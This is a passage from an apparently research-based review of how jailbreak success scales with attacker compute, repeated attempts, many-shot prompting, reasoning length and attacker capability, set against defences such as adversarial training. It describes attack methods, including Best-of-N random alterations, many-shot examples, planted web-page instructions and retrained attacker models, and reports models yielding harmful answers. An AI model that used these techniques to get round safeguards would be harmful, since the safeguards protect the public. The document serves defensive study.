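If attackers' compute grows as fast as the developer's, defence takes a constant share of the developer's compute whatever the slope. A slope below 1 makes that share grow only when attackers' compute grows faster than the developer's. If it grows more slowly, the same slope favours the developer, because an attacker with a fixed amount of compute can run fewer steps against a larger model. This calculation assumes that pretraining compute is proportional to the compute needed per query, which holds for Pythia because every model was trained on the same amount of text. Commercial developers usually train larger models on more text, so their pretraining compute grows faster than the compute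 needed to attack the resulting model.

### Could larger models tip the balance?

Howe and colleagues expect that defenders may eventually win despite the slopes. In their plot, the curves for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so when the defender spends a given share of compute, the attacker must use a larger share. If the curves keep moving this way, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. In the formula, this corresponds to c growing with model size while s stays below 1.

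The current gap is large, so the speed of this movement matters, but the paper doesn't estimate it. Suppose each tenfold increase in parameters raised the attacker's required share tenfold at a given defence share. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would then take four such increases, from the 6.7 billion parameters of the largest model in the plot to 67 trillion. If each increase only doubled the attacker's share, it would take more than 13, and no developer could build a model that large.

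It is also unclear whether the movement will continue. Howe and colleagues write that adversarial training becomes more effective on larger models, but they found that large and small models improve at similar rates, so a large model that starts with an advantage keeps it without extending it. The higher curves would then come mainly from the initial advantage, which was unreliable across tasks. When the researchers tested adversarially trained models against an attack with twice as many steps, the Pythia models remained separated by size, but the newer Qwen2.5 models differed much less.

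Other defences might improve the defender's position. Generating training examples with the gradient-based attack takes a lot of compute, and Howe and colleagues suggest that methods that need less compute, which alter the model's internal representations instead of searching for text, could raise the slope. They also didn't test combinations such as adversarial training plus a separate monitoring model.

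Even if attacks came to require more compute than defence, some attackers might still be able and willing to spend that much. Gleave pointed out in the 2024 talk that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, and judged that the overall balance hardly changes with scale.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Two earlier papers looked for such scaling laws in image recognition by relating robustness to the compute used for adversarial training: *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). According to Howe and colleagues, both groups concluded that scale alone would not fully solve the problem, at least for images.

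*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a third project, AdvXL, whose developers trained a classifier with about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. It labelled 83.9 percent of ordinary images correctly, and 71 percent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 parts in 255. The second figure was more than 10 percentage points higher than in previous work, but the attack still caused errors on about 15 percent of the images that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly.

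Image classifiers have one advantage that chatbots lack. Adversarial training looks for the model f that minimises

E[ max over t in T of Loss(f(t(x)), y) ],

where x is an input, y is the right answer and T is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each input, the trainer finds the most damaging change in T and teaches the model to withstand it. With images, researchers can define T as a limit on how much each pixel changes. Nobody can list all the ways of rewording a harmful request, so developers train against known attacks and attackers look for others. Howe's models had the same difficulty when the inserted string moved to the start of the text. The image results are therefore probably an optimistic guide to language models: progress was slow even when the defender knew the attacker's options in advance.

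### Attacks that need less compute

Howe and colleagues measured the exchange rate between attackers' and defenders' compute using attacks that search for disruptive strings, but attackers can choose methods that need less compute. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of jailbreak by the number of computing operations they used. One optimises the text mathematically, one has a language model refine its own prompts, one samples many candidates and selects among them, and one evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. Across several model families and sizes, the methods that rewrite prompts in ordinary language generally used compute most efficiently. They also had high success rates and produced text that was hard to recognise as an attack.

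This weakens the case that larger models will favour defenders, because attackers can switch to the methods that need less compute, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found that model size helped little against those. To guide a developer, an offence–defence plot would need to show the least compute that any known attack requires at each level of defence.

Wang and colleagues fitted a saturating exponential to the relation between compute and success. A simple curve of this type is

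success = M · (1 − e^(−κ/κ₀)),

where M is the ceiling and κ₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. If M were 80 percent, for example, the attack would reach 51 percent success at κ₀, 69 percent at twice that compute, and 79 percent at four times. Further compute would add almost nothing. Howe's line, by contrast, has no ceiling below 100 percent, so enough compute eventually breaks almost every example.

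The two curves can look alike over a limited range but lead to different conclusions about safety. If an attack's success rate levels off at a low ceiling, a developer can tolerate attackers with very large budgets; otherwise, safety lasts only while attackers' budgets stay small. But a ceiling applies only to a particular method, and an attacker who reaches it can try another method or make repeated attempts.

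How hard a model is to attack also depends on what the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues found misinformation easier to elicit than other harmful content. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. They also found that safety training that raised the compute needed overall left some categories disproportionately easy to break. An average over all harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is to break a model in the few categories that could cause a catastrophe.

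### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them continue for longer, which uses more inference-time compute (compute used while answering). Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra compute makes models harder to attack. They varied the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini without adversarially training the models for the tasks or telling them what kind of attack to expect.

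In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer with 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another test, the model answered factual questions from a web page containing planted instructions to output a particular word. As the model reasoned more, the attacker's success rate fell across a range of these tasks, in many cases towards zero. In some cases it rose at first, apparently because a model needs a minimum of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

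Results were worse for realistic misuse. When attackers could reword harmful requests, they often found a version that the rules didn't clearly forbid answering, and more reasoning didn't reliably stop them. Even human evaluators often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't fix a law that has loopholes. Longer reasoning may therefore protect an agent from planted instructions better than it protects a chatbot from someone seeking dangerous information.

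These experiments don't yield a single exchange rate comparable to Howe's slope, because Zaremba and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in different units for different attacks, including prompt length, number of queries and number of optimisation steps. They also found a new weakness, which is that an attacker can try to remove the defence by making the model think less.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed part of the result on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, models became less robust the longer they reasoned. This could happen because each extra step is another chance to reveal something forbidden. If that chance were 0.1 percent per step, a model would do so about 10 percent of the time over 100 steps and about 63 percent of the time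 over 1,000. A developer can avoid this exposure by hiding the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read every step.

Longer reasoning also seems to help most where other defences are already in place. McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested models that process both images and text. One of them, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust, and then the gain was significant. They propose that reasoning helps a model follow its safety rules only when the attacked input still resembles its training data. An earlier version of the paper reports that differences in model size don't explain the pattern, and that even light adversarial training (training on attacked examples) can make extra inference compute more effective. If this holds more widely, reasoning can't replace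 adversarial training, and the benefit of each depends on how much of the other the developer has used.

A developer does adversarial training once per model, but longer reasoning uses extra compute on every query, including the great majority from users who mean no harm. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, pretraining would take about six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ in total. Adversarial training that used 0.1 percent as much compute would take 6 × 10²¹ operations. Adding 9,000 tokens of reasoning to each of a billion daily queries, at two operations per parameter per token, would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations a day, 300 times as much as the adversarial training. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so only part of that compute would count as safety effort. We would need developers' own records to know how they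 actually divide their compute.

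## Why does attack success keep rising with repeated attempts?

Language models choose each word partly at random, so a refused request may succeed when an attacker tries it again. Small changes to the text add more variation. Counting attempts is a rougher measure of an attacker's effort than counting computing operations, but anyone can do it, even on commercial models whose size is secret.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how attack success changes with repeated attempts. Their program sends randomly altered copies of a harmful request until one gets a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With altered copies, the attack success rate (ASR) reached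 41 percent after 100 attempts and 78 percent after 10,000. The ASR after 10,000 attempts was 89 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Many of these successes were partly due to luck. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20 percent of the time. But after 500 attempts on three leading models, altering the prompt gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeatedly sending the original text.

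### A power law in the number of attempts

Across text, images and audio, the results lay close to the curve

−log(ASR) ≈ a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts at each request and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is zero when every request has been broken. When the ASR is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. The exponent b sets how fast that share shrinks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted the curve to the text results.

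| Model | a | b | −log(ASR) after tenfold attempts, as a share of its earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 55% |

With b = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40 percent of the unbroken requests unbroken. If 10 percent of requests are unbroken, about 4 percent will still be unbroken after ten times as many attempts, and about 1.7 percent after a hundred times as many. The 40 percent figure is less accurate at lower success rates. Starting from an ASR of 50 percent, ten times as many attempts leave 48 percent of the unbroken requests unbroken.

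Hughes and colleagues describe the exponents, b, as consistent for many models and say the models differ mainly in a. But the differences in b still have large effects. To cut −log(ASR) to a tenth, an attacker needs about 108 times as many attempts on GPT-4o mini and about 8,000 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each of the three developers, the more capable model has the lower exponent, so an attacker needs a larger increase in attempts to get the same proportional reduction in −log(ASR). This comparison covers only three pairs, though, and the developers may have trained the two models in a pair differently.

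The curve is regular enough for forecasting. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the attack success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

### Exponential for one request, slower for the average

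A power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. With p = 0.001, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99.995 percent chance in 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential fall for each individual request they checked in the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, but the average failure rate over all the requests fell far more slowly.

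Attack success keeps rising because requests differ greatly in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After N attempts, the attacker has broken nearly every request with p well above 1/N and almost none with p well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks by the same factor each time 1/N drops tenfold, it follows a power law in N.

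The derivation is short. Let f(p) be the density of p across requests, so that the expected unbroken share is the integral of (1 − p)^N · f(p). For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). If f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) near zero, substituting u = Np gives

unbroken share ≈ C · N^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) · e^(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law with exponent b only if f(p) behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

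The table compares a single request with a hypothetical mixed set in which the share of requests with p below x is x^0.4.

| Attempts | Chance that one request with p = 0.001 is unbroken | Unbroken share of the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 34% |
| 100 | 90% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.9% |

After 100,000 attempts, the requests still unbroken in the mixed set nearly all have p below 1 in 100,000. The chance that each one remains unbroken also falls exponentially with further attempts, but there are always some harder requests left.

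The shape of the curve depends on how p is distributed across requests. If every request had the same p, the average would also fall exponentially. If p were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average would fall as a power law with an exponent of 1.

This explains why Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. The attack broke every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no tail of very resistant requests to slow the average's decline, and −log(ASR) fell faster than any power of N.

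The exponent therefore depends on the set of requests as well as the model. The same model could have one exponent on HarmBench and another on requests about biological weapons. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the tail arises partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that form a neat law.

The same law appears when models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where the exponent rises with model size, from 0.19 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.37 for one with 12 billion. This gives no reason to expect the exponent for jailbreaks to rise with model size. Larger models are better at solving mathematics problems, but in a jailbreak, greater capability can help a model both to answer a harmful request and to recognise that it should refuse.

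### What happens beyond the measured range?

The long-run curve depends on the requests whose per-attempt success probability, p, is near zero, and these are the hardest to measure. If 10,000 attempts at a request all fail, its p might be 1 in 20,000, 1 in a billion, or exactly zero. If some requests had a p of zero, the attack success rate would level off below 100 percent, as in the saturating curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to other attacks. Several distributions of p can match the successes seen so far but give different success rates for larger numbers of attempts, and three papers from 2026 each assume a different distribution.

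Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The unbroken share then falls as N^(−α) at large N, so α plays the part of b. Their preferred method estimates α from n attempts at each request and extrapolates with

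unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α.

Using 100 attempts at each request, this method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider attacks strong enough to give even the safest request some minimum chance of success. Writing that minimum as 1 − e^(−μ), they show that the unbroken share at large N is proportional to

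N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

While N is well below 1/μ, the curve looks like a power law with exponent ν. Beyond that point, the exponential factor dominates and the number of remaining requests falls quickly. In the experiments, the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed from the power law under attack, while a stronger model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. This agrees with the lower exponents of the more capable models in the first table, though comparing two models from different developers can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

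Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the crossover. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a normal distribution across requests. Very small values of p are then rarer than under any power law, so the exponent keeps rising, roughly in proportion to log N. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within 100 to 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

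Biroli explains the crossover as an effect of small test sets. The average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials. Once the attack has almost certainly succeeded on every request except the hardest, the curve follows that request's exponential fall. Biroli drew random subsets of the requests and found that the crossover came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

The next table shows how far the three accounts diverge. It starts from the values that Biroli's fit implies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 100 attempts: 37 percent of requests still unbroken and an exponent of about 0.5. The middle column assumes that no request has a p below 1 in 10,000.

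| Attempts | Unbroken share, fixed exponent | Crossover to exponential | Drifting exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 0.00005% | 0.006% |

Under all three accounts, attack success rises towards 100 percent, but a developer who extrapolates with a fixed exponent will expect far more requests to keep failing than one who uses either of the other two.

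The best evidence so far favours a drifting exponent. Biroli fitted each law to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen models and compared its predictions with new attacks of up to 10,000 attempts. The drifting law's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng's Beta law was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. A plain power law was off by a factor of between 1.4 and 20, depending on how Biroli judged success. The earlier results also contain hints of a rising exponent. The curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downward, and the forecasts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* were too low where the final ASR was high.

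However, Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on one set of requests, and mostly used an attack that adds random noise inside the model. Outsiders can't do this to a commercial system. The leading commercial models could have a different tail. Settling the question for those models would take many more requests as well as more attempts, because a small set of requests produces an exponential ending whatever the true law is.

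### Errors that grow with the number of attempts

Repeated attempts also give the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers. Among requests that get only harmless answers, it will have flagged at least one answer for 63 percent after 100 attempts and for nearly all after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every flagged answer by hand. Their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten when the number of attempts is large, but they attribute this to the review, which reclassified some apparent successes after the program had stopped making attempts.

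*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the errors can be. The researchers ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the answers in several ways. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0 percent when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent when a language model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 selected answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

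In another test, researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. The model refused them all when asked once. After 100 repeats of each request, the attack success rate was 100 percent according to the phrase-matching judge and 50 percent according to the stricter one. The true figure is uncertain because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, but a single refusal is clearly weak evidence of what a model will do over 100 tries.

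A lenient judge can change the apparent scaling law. If it wrongly flags some fixed fraction of refusals, the measured p of every request can't fall below that fraction, and such a floor produces an exponential crossover. Biroli's results fit this pattern. An automated judge called Granite flagged 4.4 percent of the answers, while one built for HarmBench flagged 0.3 percent. When people checked the flagged answers blind, they found only 14 percent of Granite's harmful, compared with 79 percent of the HarmBench judge's. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the crossover began after about 100 attempts with Granite's labels but had not begun by 10,000 with the HarmBench judge's.

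Unequal budgets also distort comparisons. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second language model to search for prompts had a success rate of 60.5 percent after five calls, compared with 43.5 percent for the random-alteration attack. After 100 calls, the random-alteration attack was ahead, with 96.0 percent to 91.5 percent. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1 mini after 15 attempts.

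The same can happen when evaluators compare models instead of attacks. If a model has a low p on most requests but an extremely low p on only a few, it will look robust in a ten-attempt test and weak in a 10,000-attempt test. To claim that one generation is more robust than the last, evaluators therefore need to use the same judge and the same attempt budget for both, and preferably compare the whole curve of success against attempts.

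### More examples instead of more attempts

An attacker can also put the extra effort into one long prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds of them. The measured quantity is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. If n is the number of examples, it falls roughly as

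K · n^(−c).

In this attack, the attacker teaches the model within the prompt, whereas repeated sampling relies on one of many attempts succeeding by chance. Language models also learn well this way on harmless tasks. The same experiments found that the attack often works better on larger models, so greater capability seems to help the attacker here.

How well safety training protects against longer prompts depends on whether it changes K, which sets the height of the line on a logarithmic plot, or the exponent c, which sets its slope. If c = 0.5 and training doubles K, the attacker needs four times as many examples, whether the original number was 10 or 1,000. If training instead halves c and leaves K unchanged, the attacker needs the square of the original number, so 10 examples become 100 and 1,000 become a million. Longer prompts can therefore overcome the fixed margin from a higher K,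 but the margin from a lower exponent grows with the attacker's effort.

Schaeffer, a co-author of the many-shot paper, says fine-tuning increased the number of examples the attack needed but left the scaling law the same. A later paper, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B and found that fine-tuning on examples of the attack did change the exponent. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *best of n jailbreaking*, the earlier researchers had also trained on the attack, so that alone can't explain the different results.

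*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why enough examples in a prompt can overcome ordinary safety training. It treats the model as if it starts with prior odds on which kind of text it is continuing and updates them with each example. In a simplified version, if the prior odds of a compliant assistant are one in a million and each example doubles them, twenty examples make the odds about even. Training that makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller adds only about ten more examples. Arora and colleagues trained models to suppress a behaviour, then tried to bring it back with examples. Their law accurately predicted when it would return.

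Some evidence suggests that defences can also change the exponent for repeated attempts. According to the same reply in *best of n jailbreaking*, circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, changes the slope slightly compared with ordinary Llama 3. The attack still reached a 52 percent success rate against this defence.

Biroli's fits suggest that safety training affects both the typical p and its spread. The median p was about 50 percent for Qwen2.5-7B without safety training and about 1 percent for the safety-trained version, whose spread of log p across requests was more than five times as wide. A wide spread leaves some requests easy but makes others far harder than the typical one, which slows the attacker at large N. These levels are not strictly comparable, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each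 model.

### How low must the success probability be?

To keep an attacker's chance on one request under 1 percent over N independent attempts, a developer needs

1 − (1 − p)^N < 0.01, which gives p < 0.01/N approximately.

The permitted p is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, N, so the number of tests needed grows in proportion to N. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below a given value, a tester must see no successes in about 3/p test attempts, or 300N here.

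| Attacker's attempts | p must be below | Attempts without success needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

If attackers can make ten times as many attempts against each new generation of models, p has to fall tenfold per generation to keep the risk on each request constant. If the harm from a success also grows, the 1 percent limit has to fall.

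The extra safety effort this takes depends on how much effort each tenfold cut in p requires. If every cut takes the same additional effort, as in Gan's model of safety knowledge, the effort required grows only with the logarithm of N. If every cut multiplies the effort, as in Aschenbrenner's equation, it grows as a power of N. The experiments on repeated attempts can't show which case holds, because they measure p for finished models and not the effort developers put into lowering it.

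The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who improves the prompt between attempts raises p, and one who combines attacks can start with a higher p. When Hughes and colleagues combined random alterations with many-shot examples, the number of attempts needed for a 74 percent ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

A developer can reduce the number of attempts, N, as well as the chance that each one succeeds, p. He and colleagues note that commercial services limit how many requests a customer may send and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. If these measures limit an attacker to 100 attempts instead of 10,000, p can be a hundred times higher for the same overall risk, though an attacker with a hundred accounts can undo that gain. The developer cannot limit attempts on an open model running on the attacker's own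 computer.

### Forecasting rare failures

A company can't run hundreds of millions of tests for every dangerous request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures at the scale of a real deployment from a much smaller test. The method uses many different queries about the same danger and estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that produces only refusals in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

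The method assumes that −log p(n) follows a power law in n when n is large, where p(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. The researchers fit the power law to the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to larger n.

Suppose −log p(n) is 20 for 100 queries and 14 for 1,000, and keeps shrinking to 70 percent of its value with each tenfold increase in queries. It will be 9.8 for 10,000 queries and 6.9 for 100,000. So p(n) rises from about 2 in a billion for a test of 100 queries to about 1 in 1,000 for a deployment of 100,000. The test would almost certainly have found nothing if it sampled one answer per query.

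This forecast depends on the queries with the highest p, because they determine when the first failure occurs. Schaeffer's exponent is instead set by the requests with the lowest p, which determine how many attempts it takes before the last few fail. When one successful attack could be catastrophic, the first failure matters more than the average over a benchmark.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

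A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, because it can mean ten expected failures instead of one. Most of the tests also used a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model produces a particular sentence or keyword, which is quicker to compute than a judgment of the full answer. The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the people sending them don't adapt to what they see. If attackers find a new approach, the distribution changes and the forecast no longer applies.

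## What happens when attackers become more capable too?

Attackers can do better with the same number of attempts by switching to a stronger model. Language models can now write jailbreaks, so each new release may give attackers a better tool. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured this effect by having models of very different ability attack one another.

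### More than 600 pairs of models

The researchers used 22 open models as attackers, after retraining them to stop refusing, because safety-trained models usually decline to help with red-teaming. The 29 targets were the same 22 models in their original form, plus seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 attacker–target pairs.

Each attacker used up to four published methods for writing jailbreaks, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. A request counted as broken if any attempt worked. The figure for each attacker-target pair is the attack success rate (ASR) of the most effective method, so the results are close to the worst case.

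The attackers scored between 15 and 62 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, which served as the measure of capability. An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) across all targets rose almost linearly with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The same trend appeared on a second set of requests about catastrophic harms, where every attacker had a substantially higher ASR than on HarmBench.

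Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted attack success better than scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion. That is plausible, but models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the others, so such correlations can't isolate the skill that matters.

### Reading the capability-gap curve

For a given target, attack success follows an S-shaped curve in the capability gap between attacker and target. The researchers fitted

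logit(ASR) = k · δ + b,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score). A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the equation is a power law in disguise:

odds of a successful attack = e^b · (attacker's odds of a right answer / target's odds)^k.

The exponent k sets how strongly the gap affects the attacker's success rate, and b sets how often an evenly matched attacker succeeds. Llama 3.3 70B has fairly typical values, with a k of 1.54 and a b of 1.23. The table applies those values to an attacker that scores 60 percent and hypothetical targets with different scores.

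| Target's score | Capability gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.81 | 92% |
| 60% | 0 | 77% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 43% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 18% |
| 95% | −2.54 | 6% |

Attacks succeed 77 percent of the time when the target and attacker are equally capable, 43 percent when the target is 20 points ahead, and 6 percent when it is 35 points ahead. Success rises little when the attacker is ahead, because it is already close to its maximum when the two are level.

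The fits are weaker for the most capable targets. For o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the curve explains between 29 and 47 percent of the variation in attack success rate, compared with around 80 percent for most of the Qwen2.5 models. No attacker in the study was as capable as these four, so the upper part of their curves is extrapolated.

### What the four outliers reveal

The researchers also compared targets by the highest ASR that any attacker achieved against each. This maximum fell as the target's capability score rose, and an S-shaped curve fitted the trend with an R² of 0.83. That R² excludes four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B), which were much more robust than their capability predicted.

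These exceptions suggest that safety training can matter more than capability. Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B share the same base model and have almost the same MMLU-Pro score, at 26 and 27 percent. Their fitted curves imply that the strongest attacker in the study would succeed on about 10 percent of requests against the Llama model and nearly 90 percent against Vicuna. The Llama fit is poor, so the 10 percent is approximate, but the difference is far too large for one point of MMLU-Pro to explain.

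Safety training may also account for part of the R² of 0.83. Every target that scored above 63 percent was a commercial model, and its developer had probably put more work into safety than most open-model developers had. Comparing targets can't separate the effect of that work from the effect of capability. The curves for individual targets are better evidence, since only the attacker changes.

Panfilov and colleagues write that the compute spent on safety training would measure a target's defences better than its MMLU-Pro score does, but developers don't publish that figure. If they did, researchers could estimate how much compute it takes to lower b by a given amount, and so how much extra safety training would offset a better attacker.

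### Can a benchmark score stand for a human?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will lose effectiveness as models overtake them. To place a human on the capability curve, they assume, without giving a source, an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8 percent. That number matches a well-known estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, the older and easier test that MMLU-Pro extends. The estimate describes specialists answering questions in their own fields, and no single red-teamer is an expert in all of them.

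The forecast is sensitive to the score assumed for the human attacker. With the Llama 3.3 70B values, a person who scores 89.8 percent would succeed on 51 percent of requests against a target that scores 95 percent, while a person who scores 60 percent would succeed on 6 percent.

The predicted decline in human success also depends on how the gap is defined. The researchers tried four definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted slightly better than the logit gap they chose (average R² of 0.66 versus 0.64). Because no score exceeds 100 percent, the log-ratio gap for a person who scores 89.8 percent could not fall below ln(0.898) = −0.11, and the predicted decline would almost disappear. The researchers prefer the logit because it should better reflect progress near the top of the scale, but they had few models there to test it on.

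General knowledge is an incomplete measure of attacking skill. People reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, but the methods in their study mostly start afresh with each request. They also found that a better attack method shifts the whole curve, so that an attacker can succeed against a target further ahead of it in capability.

AI attackers also differ widely in how often they succeed. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) gave four reasoning models a set of instructions and had them hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a fully harmful answer from at least one target for 90 percent of the 70 requests, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 13 percent. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target or confused its role with the target's. The study did not retrain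 the attackers to stop refusing, which may partly explain why its results are less regular than Panfilov's.

Specialised training can also make a small model a strong attacker. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that were trained by reinforcement learning and broke much larger models. The capability-gap curve would not predict this, because it uses the same general score for an attacker with or without this training.

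### Why the public competition found almost no correlation

The R² of 0.83 seems to contradict the public competition, where capability explained only 9.7 percent of the variation in robustness. Both studies found that more capable models tend to be harder to attack, and several differences between the studies help to explain why the relationship was weaker in the competition.

Panfilov's targets ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to o3, while the competition used only leading models of its time. A narrower range of capability lowers R² even if the underlying relation is identical. If the spread shrinks to a fraction u of its original width and the scatter around a straight line stays the same,

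new R² = R²u² / (1 − R² + R²u²).

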